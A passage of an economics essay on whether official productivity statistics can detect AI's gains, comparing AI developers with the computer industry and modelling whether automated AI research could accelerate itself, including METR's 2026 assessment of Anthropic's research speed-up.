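| 1.1 | 1.4 | 0.24 |
| 1.5 | 5.2 | 0.89 |
| 2.0 | 23 | 3.9 |

The price falls by 97 percent and the industry's own gains are equally impressive in every row. Whether the rest of the economy benefits noticeably depends almost entirely on the elasticity.

Computers' share of business output rose only from 1.0 percent in 1974–90 to 1.3 percent in 1996–99, which implies a price elasticity of demand of about 1.1, meaning that quantities rose only a little faster than prices fell. This estimate is rough because it attributes all the growth in demand to price, although better software and the internet also increased demand. Hardware's share of business *income* rose more, from 1.0 to 1.8 percent, partly because a machine that loses value faster has to earn more while it lasts.

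An elasticity near 1 makes sense if computing is useful mainly in combination with other things. A bank with cheaper computers still needs staff, branches and customers, and beyond some point a faster machine helps it little. If computers could have done most of its employees' work, the bank would have replaced more of them each time prices fell, and spending on computers could have grown far beyond 1 percent of output.

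### Nordhaus's tests for explosive growth

William Nordhaus of Yale asked whether information technology was heading toward that second case. Nordhaus (2017), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, a version of an article that appeared in a journal in 2021, defines the singularity as the point at which economic growth passes 20 percent a year. His model has one kind of output, made with labor and information capital:

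output growth = capital's share × (growth in capital + growth in its productivity) + labor's share × growth in labor

If the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor is below 1, labor becomes the bottleneck. Its share of income approaches 100 percent, and output eventually grows no faster than the number of workers. If the elasticity is above 1, capital's share approaches 100 percent. Machines then make almost all output, firms reinvest part of it in more and better machines, and the growth rate keeps rising.

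Growth can take a long time to become explosive, even under favorable assumptions. In Nordhaus's simulation, which assumes constant labor, information capital that improves 10 percent a year and an elasticity of 1.25, it takes about 70 years. Wages eventually grow explosively too, although labor's share of income shrinks toward zero.

Growth would also rise if consumers readily shifted their spending toward whatever became cheaper, though only up to the growth rate of the fastest-improving industry. Nordhaus examined 89 categories of American consumer spending since 1929 and found that categories with falling prices tended to lose share of spending slightly, which slowed total growth by about 0.1 percentage points a year. Information technology was an exception, as its share rose while its prices fell. He then applied six tests to production.

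| What an approaching singularity should show | What Nordhaus found | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Elasticity between capital and labor above 1 | Estimates close to 1 | Ambiguous |
| Accelerating productivity growth | MFP growth of only 1.0 percent a year in 2000–14 | Negative |
| Rising capital share of income | Up almost 0.5 points a year since 2000 | Positive, but 80 percent only around 2100 |
| Capital growing ever faster relative to output | Ratio falling slowly since 1960 | Negative |
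| Information capital a rising part of all capital | Rising, mainly through intellectual property | Positive, but more than a century away |
| Hidden gains showing up as fast MFP growth outside IT | No broad sign of this | Negative |

In his simulation, growth passes 20 percent a year at about the time capital's share reaches 80 percent. He concluded that a singularity was at least about a century away.

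Nordhaus's tests show convincingly that, up to about 2014, half a century of steeply falling computer prices had not made machines a general substitute for workers. The tests are much weaker as a forecast, because he extended recent trends in a straight line, while in his own model the trends curve upward and growth still looks ordinary for decades.

The elasticity could also change. In Nordhaus's example, cutting a cockpit crew from two pilots to one doubles output per pilot, and cutting it from one to none removes the limit. A technology that assists workers can have an elasticity near 1 for a long time and then a much higher one once it can do the whole job.

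The tests also concern machines that replace labor in producing goods and services, which Nordhaus distinguishes from models in which research accelerates. In those models, growth can explode if each addition to knowledge makes the next one easier, even if computers have not first taken over a large share of consumer spending. He considered this unlikely, because productivity growth had not accelerated and because such models leave out diminishing returns to research. The slow rise in computers' share of output is therefore good evidence of how far computers replaced workers, but much weaker evidence of how fast a technology could improve if it replaced the researchers who develop it.

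## What official statistics can see of AI producers today

AI developers are working in an economy where productivity is growing faster than it did during the computer boom, when it barely grew. BLS's *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* reports 2.1 percent growth between the third quarters of 2025 and 2026, well above the 0.84 percent a year of 1973–87. Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) reports an annual rate of 3.6 percent for the latest quarter alone. Together the two figures imply an annual rate of only about 1.6 percent for the previous three quarters, so one good quarter is weak evidence of a new trend.

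BLS's *Total Factor Productivity* (2026) has the longer record for private business outside farming.

| Average growth, percent per year | 1990–2000 | 2000–07 | 2007–19 | 2019–25 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output per hour | 2.2 | 2.7 | 1.5 | 2.2 | 3.0 | 2.2 |
| MFP | 0.9 | 1.3 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 0.8 |

Since 2019, multifactor productivity has grown roughly twice as fast as Oliner and Sichel estimate it did in 1974–95, but much more slowly than the 1.68 percent a year that Baily and Gordon give for the postwar boom. Economists disagree about whether AI contributed to the improvement.

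### Whether AI explains the pickup

Federal Reserve Board staff economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues concluded in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (2026) that AI's effect on national productivity has so far been small. They attribute the recent productivity pickup mainly to causes that predate the spread of generative AI, which produces text, images or computer code on request. They expect large and lasting effects later.

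The recent MFP figures fit this view. MFP growth fell by almost half in 2025, while firms were adopting AI quickly. A year earlier, retail trade and agriculture had led the gains, according to BLS's *Total Factor Productivity for Major Industries* (2025), and neither is an obvious place to look for the effects of generative AI. However, single-year MFP figures are noisy, and the 2025 figure is preliminary.

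Surveys also suggest that most firms had not used AI enough to change the national figures. Fewer than 4 percent of American businesses used AI to produce goods and services in 2023. Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the U.S. Economy*, puts adoption at about 18 percent of firms by the end of 2025. Both figures come from Census Bureau data, but they may not define use in the same way. In a survey of executives, Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Productivity, and Work*, found that AI use was widespread but shallow and that measured gains lagged behind the gains executives perceived.

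*Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) reviews a field study in which an AI assistant made call center staff 14 percent more productive. As a rough calculation, suppose that the 18 percent of firms using AI do 18 percent of the country's work, and that they use AI for a fifth of that work and become 14 percent more productive at it. National productivity would then be 0.5 percent higher. Spread over three years, that is less than 0.2 points a year, while growth in output per hour has risen by 0.7 points since 2007–19.

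If AI users did twice as large a share of the country's work and used AI for twice as much of their own work, the gain would be about 0.7 points a year, enough to explain the whole pickup. The surveys alone are therefore not enough to determine how much of the pickup AI explains, although the evidence of shallow use favors the lower figure.

In *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, the economist Alex Imas sees signs of AI's productivity gains in the national statistics. Imas had first written that the gains found in studies of individual workers were not yet visible there, but changed position in March 2026 after a large upward revision to the official data. The slowdown in MFP growth in 2025 makes the new position hard to accept, unless gains from AI were offsetting a worse slowdown elsewhere.

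The Productivity Institute's *U.S. Productivity Growth Revival Appears* estimates that trend productivity growth has risen to 2.5 percent a year, from under 2 percent in 2009–19, but raises the possibility that official statistics undercount hours worked. Employers can include unauthorized immigrants in the headcounts they report to the BLS, but the unemployment insurance records that the BLS uses to correct those headcounts leave them out. If the correction removes people who are still working, measured hours are too low and output per hour is too high. An error that grew to 1 percent of all hours over two years would add half a percentage point a year to measured productivity growth.

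Much of the better-known disagreement is about the future. In *Will AI Investments Pay Off?* (Wells 2026), Erik Brynjolfsson speaks of "creating the potential" for massive gains, while Daron Acemoglu of MIT argues that the tasks current models can do are unlikely to add up to very large gains. Both views are consistent with the finding that the effect so far is small.

AI could also raise labor productivity through capital deepening, as computers did in the late 1990s. Carollo and colleagues document a sharp rise in spending on data centers and the chips inside them. The detailed official figures for capital end in 2024, when information processing equipment added 0.3 percentage points to the growth of capital, less than the year before. Capital has a weight of a little over a third, so this added about 0.1 points to output growth, compared with 0.6 points from computer hardware alone in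 1996–99. More recent spending may have raised the contribution, but some of it pays for higher prices, because data centers have driven up the price of memory chips, whereas chip prices were collapsing in the 1990s.

### How fast AI developers are improving

No official series covers AI developers alone. Software publishing is the closest industry with published data. Carollo and colleagues report that companies producing AI models now produce a "noticeable fraction" of the software industry's output. In BLS's *Productivity and Costs by Industry* (2026), output per hour at software publishers rose 4.0 percent in 2024 and 12.9 percent in 2025.

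This is almost six times the national rate for 2025, so the official data include at least one fast-growing industry close to AI. But the same industry has averaged 9.7 percent a year since 1987, long before generative AI. The 2025 figure seems to reflect a good year for software and does not show that AI developers are booming.

Technical estimates show much faster progress. Gundlach and others (2026), cited by Carollo and colleagues, estimate that better algorithms make models three times more efficient each year. At that rate, a result that took $30 million of computing one year would take about $10 million the next, if the price of computing stayed the same.

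A threefold gain in efficiency in one year cuts the cost of a given result by two-thirds, a fall of 110 log points. Computer processor prices fell roughly 20 percent a year from the 1950s to the 1980s, or 22 log points, and chip makers' MFP grew 31 log points a year in 1974–90. At the pace of processor prices, AI's yearly gain would have taken almost five years.

The computer indexes covered improvements in machines but not in programs, so they are not quite comparable to the threefold estimate, which covers only algorithms. Including progress in AI chips would raise that estimate.

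A threefold gain in efficiency also means less than a threefold gain in MFP, because developers achieve it by running many experiments and paying many researchers, and both are inputs. If output per unit of computing triples while a company doubles its research staff and triples the computing it uses for experiments, MFP growth must be lower than 110 points. Estimating how much lower would require cost data for the whole industry.

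The choice of method for measuring prices matters even more for AI than it did for computers. One approach tracks the price of the cheapest model that reaches a given level of performance, such as a certain score on a test. If that price falls from $10 to $2 for the same amount of text within a year, the price of that level of performance has fallen 80 percent. Another approach tracks the price of the best model. A customer who always buys the best model might pay $10 in both years and get a better one the second time, but this method would show no change, just as BEA's old computer index did.

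The true fall in price for this customer depends on how much the improvement is worth. A hedonic index could estimate that from the prices of models of different quality sold at the same time, but quality is hard to measure. A computer that carries out twice as many instructions per second is twice as fast, whereas a model that scores 80 percent on a test isn't necessarily twice as good as one that scores 40. Baily and colleagues point out that models have overtaken people on one test after another, so researchers have needed ever harder ones, and that experts dispute how well test scores reflect performance on practical work.

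Denison complained that BEA's index missed what a computer was worth to its user. This complaint applies more strongly to AI, because speed and memory were at least stable measures that computer buyers used themselves.

BEA has no AI price index. Highfill, Wasshausen and Prunchak (2025), in *Concepts and Challenges of Measuring Production of Artificial Intelligence*, write that until government agencies collect prices for AI products, BEA would probably have to rely on private data. For now, statisticians deflate off-the-shelf software with a general software index based on BLS prices, which BEA adjusts for changes in quality.

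The software price index may be moving in the wrong direction. Carollo and colleagues report that software prices have recently risen and suggest that AI features in new versions may be part of the reason. Suppose a software company adds an AI assistant to a program and raises its price from $100 to $110. If the assistant is worth $10 to buyers, real output has risen 10 percent and the quality-adjusted price has not changed. A statistician who ignores the assistant records 10 percent inflation and no growth in output.

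### How an AI company's research enters the accounts

Much of what AI developers produce is research for their own use, which the national accounts include. BEA's *Private Fixed Investment* (2019) defines fixed assets as those that firms use in production for more than a year, and its measure of investment includes software and research that a firm produces for itself.

Highfill and colleagues give the example of a telephone company that builds its own AI system for customer service. It spends $50 on research to develop the AI, then $50 on writing software that uses it. BEA adds $100 to investment and to GDP, even though the company has sold nothing.

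AI developers also train models, using large amounts of computing to fit them to data. Highfill and colleagues do not give training its own category. By their logic, the experiments before a training run are research, and the finished model is either research or in-house software. BLS recently moved research for in-house software from its software category to research and development, so more of this work probably now counts as research.

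The problem is much the same in either category, because neither product has a sale price. BEA bases its research figures mainly on surveys of what firms spend. The real output it calculates from this spending depends on the productivity assumption built into the deflator.

Landefeld and Grimm explained in 2000 that BEA deflated in-house software with a cost-based price index, which is built from the prices of inputs. If programmers' pay rises 4 percent and nothing else changes, the index also rises about 4 percent. Measured real output can then grow only as fast as the firm adds programmers and equipment, so measured MFP growth is roughly zero by construction, no matter how much more productive the programmers become.

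BEA seems to have relaxed this assumption since. Its index for in-house software, listed on the Federal Reserve website FRED as *Price Index for Private Fixed Investment in Intellectual Property Products*, fell from 95.9 in 2019 to 89.8 in 2023. A longer FRED table starts at 109.5 in 1985, so the index fell about 0.5 percent a year over 38 years. Hourly pay at software publishers rose about 5 percent a year over much the same period, and an index of costs alone would have risen with it, so BEA is presumably allowing for some productivity growth. If the cost of writing software rose 3 percent a year, the allowance would be about 3.5 percent a year.

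An allowance of that size is far closer to zero than to a threefold gain. Suppose an AI company spends $5 billion on research in each of two years. In the first year its researchers halve the computing needed for a given result, and in the second, with more help from AI, they cut it by three-quarters. The second year's research achieved twice as much for the same money. If the deflator falls 1 percent, the accounts will show that real research output rose about 1 percent.

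A company that used AI to make its research cheaper would look even worse in official statistics. If it repeated the first year's progress for $2.5 billion, its recorded research output would fall by about half.

The constant price index for computers had the same effect before 1985, but BEA could replace it because manufacturers published list prices and specifications. A half-finished training method has no list price or specifications, and even its developers may not know its value until they have sold a model that uses it.

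A research boom inside an AI company could still show up in the official data as higher research spending. Research and development contributed 0.7 points of the 2.7 percent growth in business capital in 2024, more than information processing equipment did. But higher spending would not show that research had become more productive. BLS counts accumulated research as capital, so extra research spending raises measured inputs along with measured output, and MFP growth changes little. The clearest evidence would come later, when the company sold better models and customers used them.

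### What AI developers' sales could add to the total

An industry's contribution to MFP growth is its output weight times its own MFP growth. Nonfarm business output is roughly $25 trillion a year, and the table uses several round figures for AI developers' sales and two rates of MFP growth. The slower rate, 17 percent, is the rate for computer makers in 1974–90, including the gains from their chips. The faster rate, 110 percent, is certainly too high because it treats the whole threefold gain in efficiency as MFP growth.

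| AI developers' yearly sales | Output weight (%) | Contribution at 17% MFP growth (points per year) | Contribution at 110% MFP growth (points per year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 billion | 0.2 | 0.03 | 0.22 |
| $100 billion | 0.4 | 0.07 | 0.44 |
| $500 billion | 2 | 0.34 | 2.2 |
| $2.5 trillion | 10 | 1.7 | 11 |

At $100 billion of sales and the computer industry's rate of progress, AI developers would add 0.07 points to MFP growth, too little to detect in the national figures. At the faster rate they would add 0.44 points, more than half of all MFP growth in 2025. AI developers would therefore be harder to overlook than computer makers were, because their technology is improving so much faster. They would also become visible quickly if their sales kept growing. If sales reached 2 percent of output, the faster rate would more than triple 2025's MFP growth.

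Even so, contributions of this size depend on two conditions that do not hold at present. First, a price index must capture the improvement. Second, buyers must get more done with the better models, because most AI that businesses buy is not a final product.

Highfill and colleagues illustrate the second point with a firm that designs custom software. It pays $25 for three months' use of an AI tool that writes code, and sells the resulting software for $100. Because the license lasts less than a year, the $25 is an intermediate input, like electricity, not an investment. GDP is $100, of which $25 is the AI company's value added and $75 is the design firm's.

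Now suppose the tool becomes three times better at the same price, but the design firm produces no more than before. With an ideal price index, the AI company's output rises to $75 at the old prices. The design firm's purchases also rise to $75, so its value added falls to $25. GDP is still $100, because an apparent productivity loss at the design firm cancels the AI company's apparent gain.

If the better tool instead lets the design firm make $130 of software with the same staff, GDP rises by $30 whether or not statisticians adjust the tool's price. A bad AI price index would only shift credit for the AI company's progress to the design firm, as bad chip price indexes once shifted credit from chip makers to computer makers.

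When AI is sold to American businesses, its effect on measured national output depends mostly on what those businesses produce and how well statisticians measure it. An AI price index directly affects that output only where AI is a final product, which means subscriptions bought by consumers, sales abroad, and software that firms buy and keep for years.

Official statistics are weak at measuring what AI producers' customers produce. Landefeld and Grimm wrote in 2000 that, even after BEA had adopted a better method for banking, statisticians still estimated about 20 percent of GDP from costs and inputs, including education and certain financial services. Productivity gains in these industries cannot appear in the figures because the method ties output to inputs. The executives surveyed by Baslandze and colleagues expect the largest gains from AI in finance and high-skill services, so at least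 some of the gains may come where the statistics are least able to measure them.

An article published by the IMF (2026) argues that statistics may be missing AI's gains just as they missed the early gains from information technology. It warns that central banks might then raise interest rates too much because they underestimate how much the economy can grow. The comparison with information technology holds for computer makers before 1985 but is weaker for the firms that used computers, which show little sign of a hidden boom.

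BEA staff have started to work on the gaps. Highfill and colleagues propose a satellite account, a supplementary set of statistics that would gather AI production from the many industries where it is now mixed with other output. They warn that such accounts often take years to develop. Federal surveys asked companies about AI research in 2019 but have not done so consistently since. BEA's *Reclassifying Own-Account Data as a Capital Asset* presents trial estimates that treat the data firms collect for their own use as an investment, following a 2025 change in the international rules.

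These changes would show how much AI developers produce and invest. To show how fast they are improving, BEA would also need quality-adjusted prices for AI, like those it recently began using from a private research firm, 451 Research, for cloud computing. AI prices would cover the models that companies sell, but the research they keep to themselves would still have no price.

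## Whether AI research feeds on its own output more than chip-making did

Chip makers sustained their progress by hiring more researchers, and the faster computers that resulted made engineers more productive but did not replace them. People who expect AI to speed up its own development think that AI itself will do the research. A company whose model was as good as its research staff could get more research done by running more copies of the model, and improvements to the model's software would let the same computers run more copies.

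### When the product does the research

A hypothetical company has AI systems that do all of its research and a fixed stock of computers. The field has accumulated 100,000 researcher-months of work, and the company's computers can run AI systems equal to 10,000 researchers, so doubling the accumulated total takes ten months. The next doubling requires 200,000 researcher-months. How long it takes depends on how much software efficiency, meaning the amount of research the AI can do on a given set of computers, has improved in the meantime.

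The table shows two such companies. Each doubling of accumulated research makes the software 2.4 times as efficient at company A and 1.7 times as efficient at company B. For simplicity, the gains arrive only at the end of each doubling.

| Doubling | Work needed (researcher-months) | A: researchers | A: months taken | B: researchers | B: months taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 100,000 | 10,000 | 10.0 | 10,000 | 10.0 |
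| Second | 200,000 | 24,000 | 8.3 | 17,000 | 11.8 |
| Third | 400,000 | 57,600 | 6.9 | 28,900 | 13.8 |
| Fourth | 800,000 | 138,000 | 5.8 | 49,100 | 16.3 |
| Fifth | 1,600,000 | 332,000 | 4.8 | 83,500 | 19.2 |

Company A speeds up, while Company B keeps improving but at a slowing pace. The dividing line is exactly 2 because each doubling needs twice as much work as the one before, so it takes the same time only if the workforce has also doubled.

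The idea production function gives the same condition. In that function, the growth rate of the technology *A* is α × S^λ × A^(−β), where *S* is research effort. If AI supplies all the effort on a fixed set of computers, then *S* is proportional to *A*, and the function becomes:

growth rate of A = constant × A^(λ − β)

Growth speeds up as *A* rises if λ is larger than β, and slows down if λ is smaller. Researchers call the ratio λ ÷ β the returns to software research, or *r*. When λ is 1, doubling the accumulated research multiplies efficiency by 2^r, so efficiency more than doubles if *r* is above 1.

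For chips, the value of β depended on whether one measured progress by the number of transistors or by their width. AI research doesn't have this ambiguity, because *A* has to be the amount of research work a given computer can do. That is the quantity that feeds back into research.

### Why chips met the condition and did not accelerate

With λ at 1 and β at 0.2, *r* for chips was 5. Each doubling of accumulated research multiplied the number of transistors on a chip by 2^5, or 32, so the industry was far above the threshold.

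Growth in transistor counts did not accelerate, because transistors don't do research. Research effort grew about 7 percent a year because companies hired more people, and transistor counts grew five times as fast, at a steady 35 percent a year. If each doubling of transistor counts had also doubled research effort, and the first doubling had taken two years, each later doubling would have taken 43 percent less time than the one before, and in this calculation transistor counts would have become infinite in less than five years.

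Computers helped engineers design chips, but people and factories still limited how fast chips improved. A high *r* therefore matters only once the loop is closed, meaning the product can do all of the research. Suppose AI takes over nine-tenths of AI research and people still do the other tenth at their old speed. If every project needs both parts, research can go at most ten times faster, however good the AI gets at its share. An AI developer would then be like a chip maker with excellent design software. This limit disappears when people's share falls to zero, much as in Nordhaus's example of a cockpit that no longer needs a pilot.

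### Estimates for AI software

*Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025), published by the research organization Forethought, makes the fullest case that AI would pass the threshold. Eth and Davidson deliberately hold hardware constant. Many skeptics of runaway AI progress point out that better chips take years to develop and manufacture, but a loop that ran on software alone would not have to wait for them.

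They start from an AI system that can replace any remote worker in AI research. They argue that soon after it arrived, companies could run orders of magnitude more automated researchers than there are leading human ones, so progress would jump. Whether progress then kept accelerating would depend on *r*.

When growth is steady, the production function implies that *r* equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Eth and Davidson compare past gains in AI software with growth in the number of human researchers in the field, and conclude that the software has probably improved faster. In image recognition, one of their examples, OpenAI found that the computing needed to run a program at a given level of accuracy fell to one-eighteenth between 2012 and 2017, so efficiency doubled about every 15 months. For *r* to be above 1, research effort in image recognition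 must have grown by less than 74 percent a year. At the threefold yearly gain that Carollo and colleagues cite for recent models, *r* would be above 1 as long as effort less than tripled each year. Few fields triple their staff every year, so the condition looks easy to meet if effort is measured only by the number of people.

Measured efficiency also leaves out new capabilities. Eth and Davidson distinguish doing the same task with less computing from doing tasks that earlier systems could not do at all, and only the first is easy to measure. New capabilities could produce better AI researchers, not just more of them, which would strengthen the feedback loop.

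Two other omissions weaken the estimate of *r*. Thousands of copies of one model may duplicate each other's work, which would lower λ and therefore *r*, and software cannot improve forever. Davidson and Houlden add both effects to the model in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*. Their paper does not independently confirm the estimate, because it relies heavily on the same figures as the earlier paper, which Besiroglu and colleagues at Epoch AI published in 2024.

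Passing the threshold by a small margin would not be very dramatic in itself. Suppose software can still improve about 1,000-fold, or ten doublings, and the first doubling takes six months.

| Returns to software research, *r* | Time for the tenth doubling (months) | Time for all ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.3 | 1.7 years |
| 1.25 | 1.7 | 2.9 years |
| 1 | 6 | 5 years |
| 0.8 | 29 | 12.3 years |

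The starting speed matters just as much. If the jump in research effort cut the first doubling from six months to one month, every time in the table would be a sixth as long, and even with *r* at 0.8, the ten doublings would take about two years. The dispute over whether *r* is above or below 1 can therefore distract from the more basic question of how much faster research would go when AI first took it over.

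### Experiments need computers

All this treats research as labor alone, but AI researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Carollo and colleagues describe research at AI companies as mostly small training runs that try out new methods, with the successful methods going into the final, very large run. Without spare computers, a million automated researchers could think of improvements but could not find out which ones worked.

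Eth and Davidson discuss this obstacle, and it is the main objection to their conclusion. To see what it does to the condition, split research effort into labor and computing for experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a version that comes from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

software progress = constant × labor^0.55 × experiment computing^0.45

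If AI supplies the labor and computing is fixed, doubling the software's efficiency doubles labor but multiplies total effort by only 2^0.55, a 46 percent increase. Growth then speeds up only if β is below 0.55, instead of below 1.

In the past, researchers and computing were both growing, so some of the progress that seemed to come from extra researchers really came from extra computers. In a made-up but plausible case, each year software efficiency triples, the number of researchers grows 50 percent and computing for experiments triples. The table shows what *r* would be in this case for different weights on labor if hardware were held fixed from now on.

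| Weight on labor | Weight on experiment computing | β implied by the past | *r* with hardware fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.37 | 2.7 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.50 | 1.6 |
| 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.65 | 0.84 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.68 | 0.73 |

From the same history, AI comes out well above the threshold if computing is ignored and below it if computing is given nearly half the weight. An estimate of *r* based only on the number of researchers is therefore likely to be too high if computing for experiments has grown faster than staff.

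Economists usually base such weights on what each input is paid. Douglas and Verstyuk (2025), in *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, gave computing a weight of 0.2 and people 0.8, because payroll takes about 80 percent of value added at American research organizations. These weights fit the long record fairly well. Computing power doubled about every two years, while AI papers and patents doubled about every ten. If computing had been the dominant input, output should have grown much faster. But the weights describe research organizations in general over several decades. A company that trains models on tens of thousands of processors presumably spends a much larger share of its research budget on computing, so weights near one-half seem more realistic for the leading AI developers.

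Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms have also reduced the compute each experiment needs, so a fixed set of computers can run more experiments every year. This answers the simple objection that a fixed stock of hardware means a fixed number of experiments. It is a weaker reply to the calculation above, because compute per experiment was falling in the past too, and the β estimated from past progress already includes that effect. It would raise *r* only if compute per experiment began to fall faster, relative to other software progress, than it used to. Automated researchers might achieve this by planning tests better or stopping bad ones sooner, but there is little evidence either way.

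A stronger form of the objection is that the formula is too generous because it always lets more labor make up for missing computers, which would be impossible if the two had to be used in fixed proportions. A discussion of a post by Kwa, a researcher at METR, applies the same logic to coding. If a researcher spent half their time on other work, and each unit of that work needed a set amount of code, instant coding would let them do at most twice as much. In one participant's experience, a team could test more product ideas than before but found good ones about as often.

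The other obstacle is time. Training a new generation of model can take months, and each cycle of the loop takes at least as long as its slowest step. The reply about efficiency is stronger here, but it involves a trade-off. With a tenfold gain in efficiency, a developer could repeat a 100-day training run in 10 days and get a model no better than the old one, or train for about 32 days and get a model with the equivalent of 3.2 times as much training. Some improvements, such as better prompts and better software around the model, need no new training run.

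In practice hardware would not stay fixed, as Eth and Davidson point out, and every added data center would help. But the speed of the loop would then depend partly on construction, electricity and money, as it did for chip makers who needed new factories.

### How fast Anthropic is improving its models

The best evidence today on how much AI research feeds on its own output is METR's investigation of Anthropic, which found capabilities on well-specified tasks advancing about twice as fast as before. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time investigators worked at the company for eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews, and examined internal data on test scores, computing, staff numbers and AI use.

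The central measurement is an internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests into one number. Since October 2025 it has risen 1.9 times as fast as from March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. METR was confident that faster growth in the computing used for training did not explain the speed-up. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the current acceleration, and thought other causes had played a larger part in late 2025.

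When METR included other developers' models, the speed-up fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier models may have scored lower than they should have, which would make its later progress look faster. Anthropic may also tune its models to tests less than its rivals do, which would make the comparison unfair. The index may be losing precision too, because Anthropic's models already score close to the maximum on many of the tests.

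Outsiders cannot settle which reading is right. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the investigators had found most informative, to keep it from competitors, and that much of this evidence had more than one plausible interpretation. Bot Mutiny reports that the hidden material included estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks, so the public has to rely on METR's account of the quantities that matter most for *r*. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration in the next year, and also that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, where AI is strongest.

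A doubling of pace is a larger change than any in the history of chips. When the industry moved from a three-year to a two-year cycle in the 1990s, it became 50% faster. It kept that pace until 2014 without speeding up again, so the current acceleration in AI does not by itself prove that another will follow.

### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that AI has made Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. The figure follows from METR's numbers, since 80 percent of a 90 percent speed-up is 72 percent, so it is not an independent measurement.

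The 1.7 speed-up shocked the researchers who estimated it. Three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their forecasting model had given less than a 4 percent chance of a speed-up that large by November 2026. They responded mainly by changing their forecasts, and they now expect an AI that could replace a company's entire human research staff to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. Their simplest method assumes the recent pace continues without accelerating further, and gives a date of July or September 2027, depending on whether they allow for uncertainty in the model's parameters. Extending staff members' own estimates of how much AI helps them gives mid-2028. When they kept only the model runs that matched the 1.7 figure, the median date was February 2027, but also requiring the runs to match a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026 made the forecasts later. They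 published quickly and warned that the modeling might contain errors.

The result may be surprising because the model was wrong or because the measurement was too high, and probably both are partly true. If METR's figure of 1.4 for all developers is closer to the truth, the same 80 percent share gives an AI speed-up of about 1.3, which would not have been very surprising. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 this year.

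Doubling overall progress requires much more than doubling what researchers get done. Cotra (2026) works this out step by step in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment.

1. A model's capability depends on both its software and the computing used to train it. If the two normally contribute equally and only software speeds up, software has to advance three times as fast to double the total. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra uses a range of two to three.
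2. Software progress depends on both labor and computing for experiments. If each has a weight of one-half and computing grows no faster than before, labor has to rise by the square of the speed-up, or four to nine times.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so researchers need ever more help just to hold the new pace. After some months of this, the figure might be about ten.

Staff at Anthropic informally estimate that internal models make them about 12 times as productive. This is close to Cotra's comparison, in which each researcher gets ten days for every day that passes outside. Cotra doubts that Anthropic could have achieved the same by hiring any number of people.

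Tadepalli disputes the second step. When researchers become more productive, each extra experiment becomes more valuable, so a sensible company would also give them more computing. If labor and experiment computing both triple, software progress triples without a ninefold gain in labor. On Tadepalli's estimate, AI's own share of the acceleration then falls below half.

METR's confidence that training computing did not drive the speed-up does not rule out Tadepalli's argument, because experiments are a separate use of computers. But Tadepalli argues from Anthropic's incentives, without figures on what it actually did. If AI made experiments more worthwhile and Anthropic then ran more of them, AI was one cause of the whole gain. A similar question of credit arose when cheaper computers led firms in other industries to buy more of them. For the closed loop, Tadepalli's version matters more,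 since a speed-up that depends on adding computers would fade if the supply of computers stopped growing.

### What the laboratories report

Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic estimated the speed-up at no less than 1.5 times in the documents released with one recent model, and at about 1.7 times in those released with a later one. Shortly before METR's assessment appeared, Anthropic also told prospective shareholders that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatically accelerated progress. The company meets that threshold when overall progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. Cotra thinks it had already done so. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that even the July models had passed an early warning threshold, though it agrees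 that catastrophic risk from them was low.

A company's statements about its own speed deserve some caution, though its incentives are mixed, since fast progress attracts investors but crossing a safety threshold invites scrutiny. When the figures come from asking staff, the method is a bigger weakness than the incentives. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier survey of Anthropic's employees and thought it provided little evidence, because the sample was small, the questions were coarse, their framing was a problem, and people have difficulty judging how much AI speeds them up.

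Experiments are not currently a good alternative. METR had found that AI tools from early 2025 slowed experienced software developers down. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes newer data in which AI probably speeds developers up, but the randomized trials that produced the first result have become less reliable. Estimates like the 12-fold figure therefore lack a firm check, yet forecasts use them. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) estimates how long the gain in coding speed takes to double and extends the trend until AI is worth more to a company than its human programmers. If staff overestimate the gain by a constant factor, the forecast date is too early, and if that factor grows each year, the trend itself is wrong.

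OpenAI's evidence is thinner. The newsletter Latent Space reported that the company's Jakub Pachocki called GPT-6 Astra the automated research intern he had wanted. That describes an assistant to researchers but does not measure how much faster they work.

### Giving models a researcher's tasks

Epoch AI tested whether models could do its own staff's work. The tasks include planning research projects, analyzing data and designing graphics. Reviewers grade each result item by item against the standard for an employee, and a score of 100 percent would mean that Epoch could safely hand the task over to a model.

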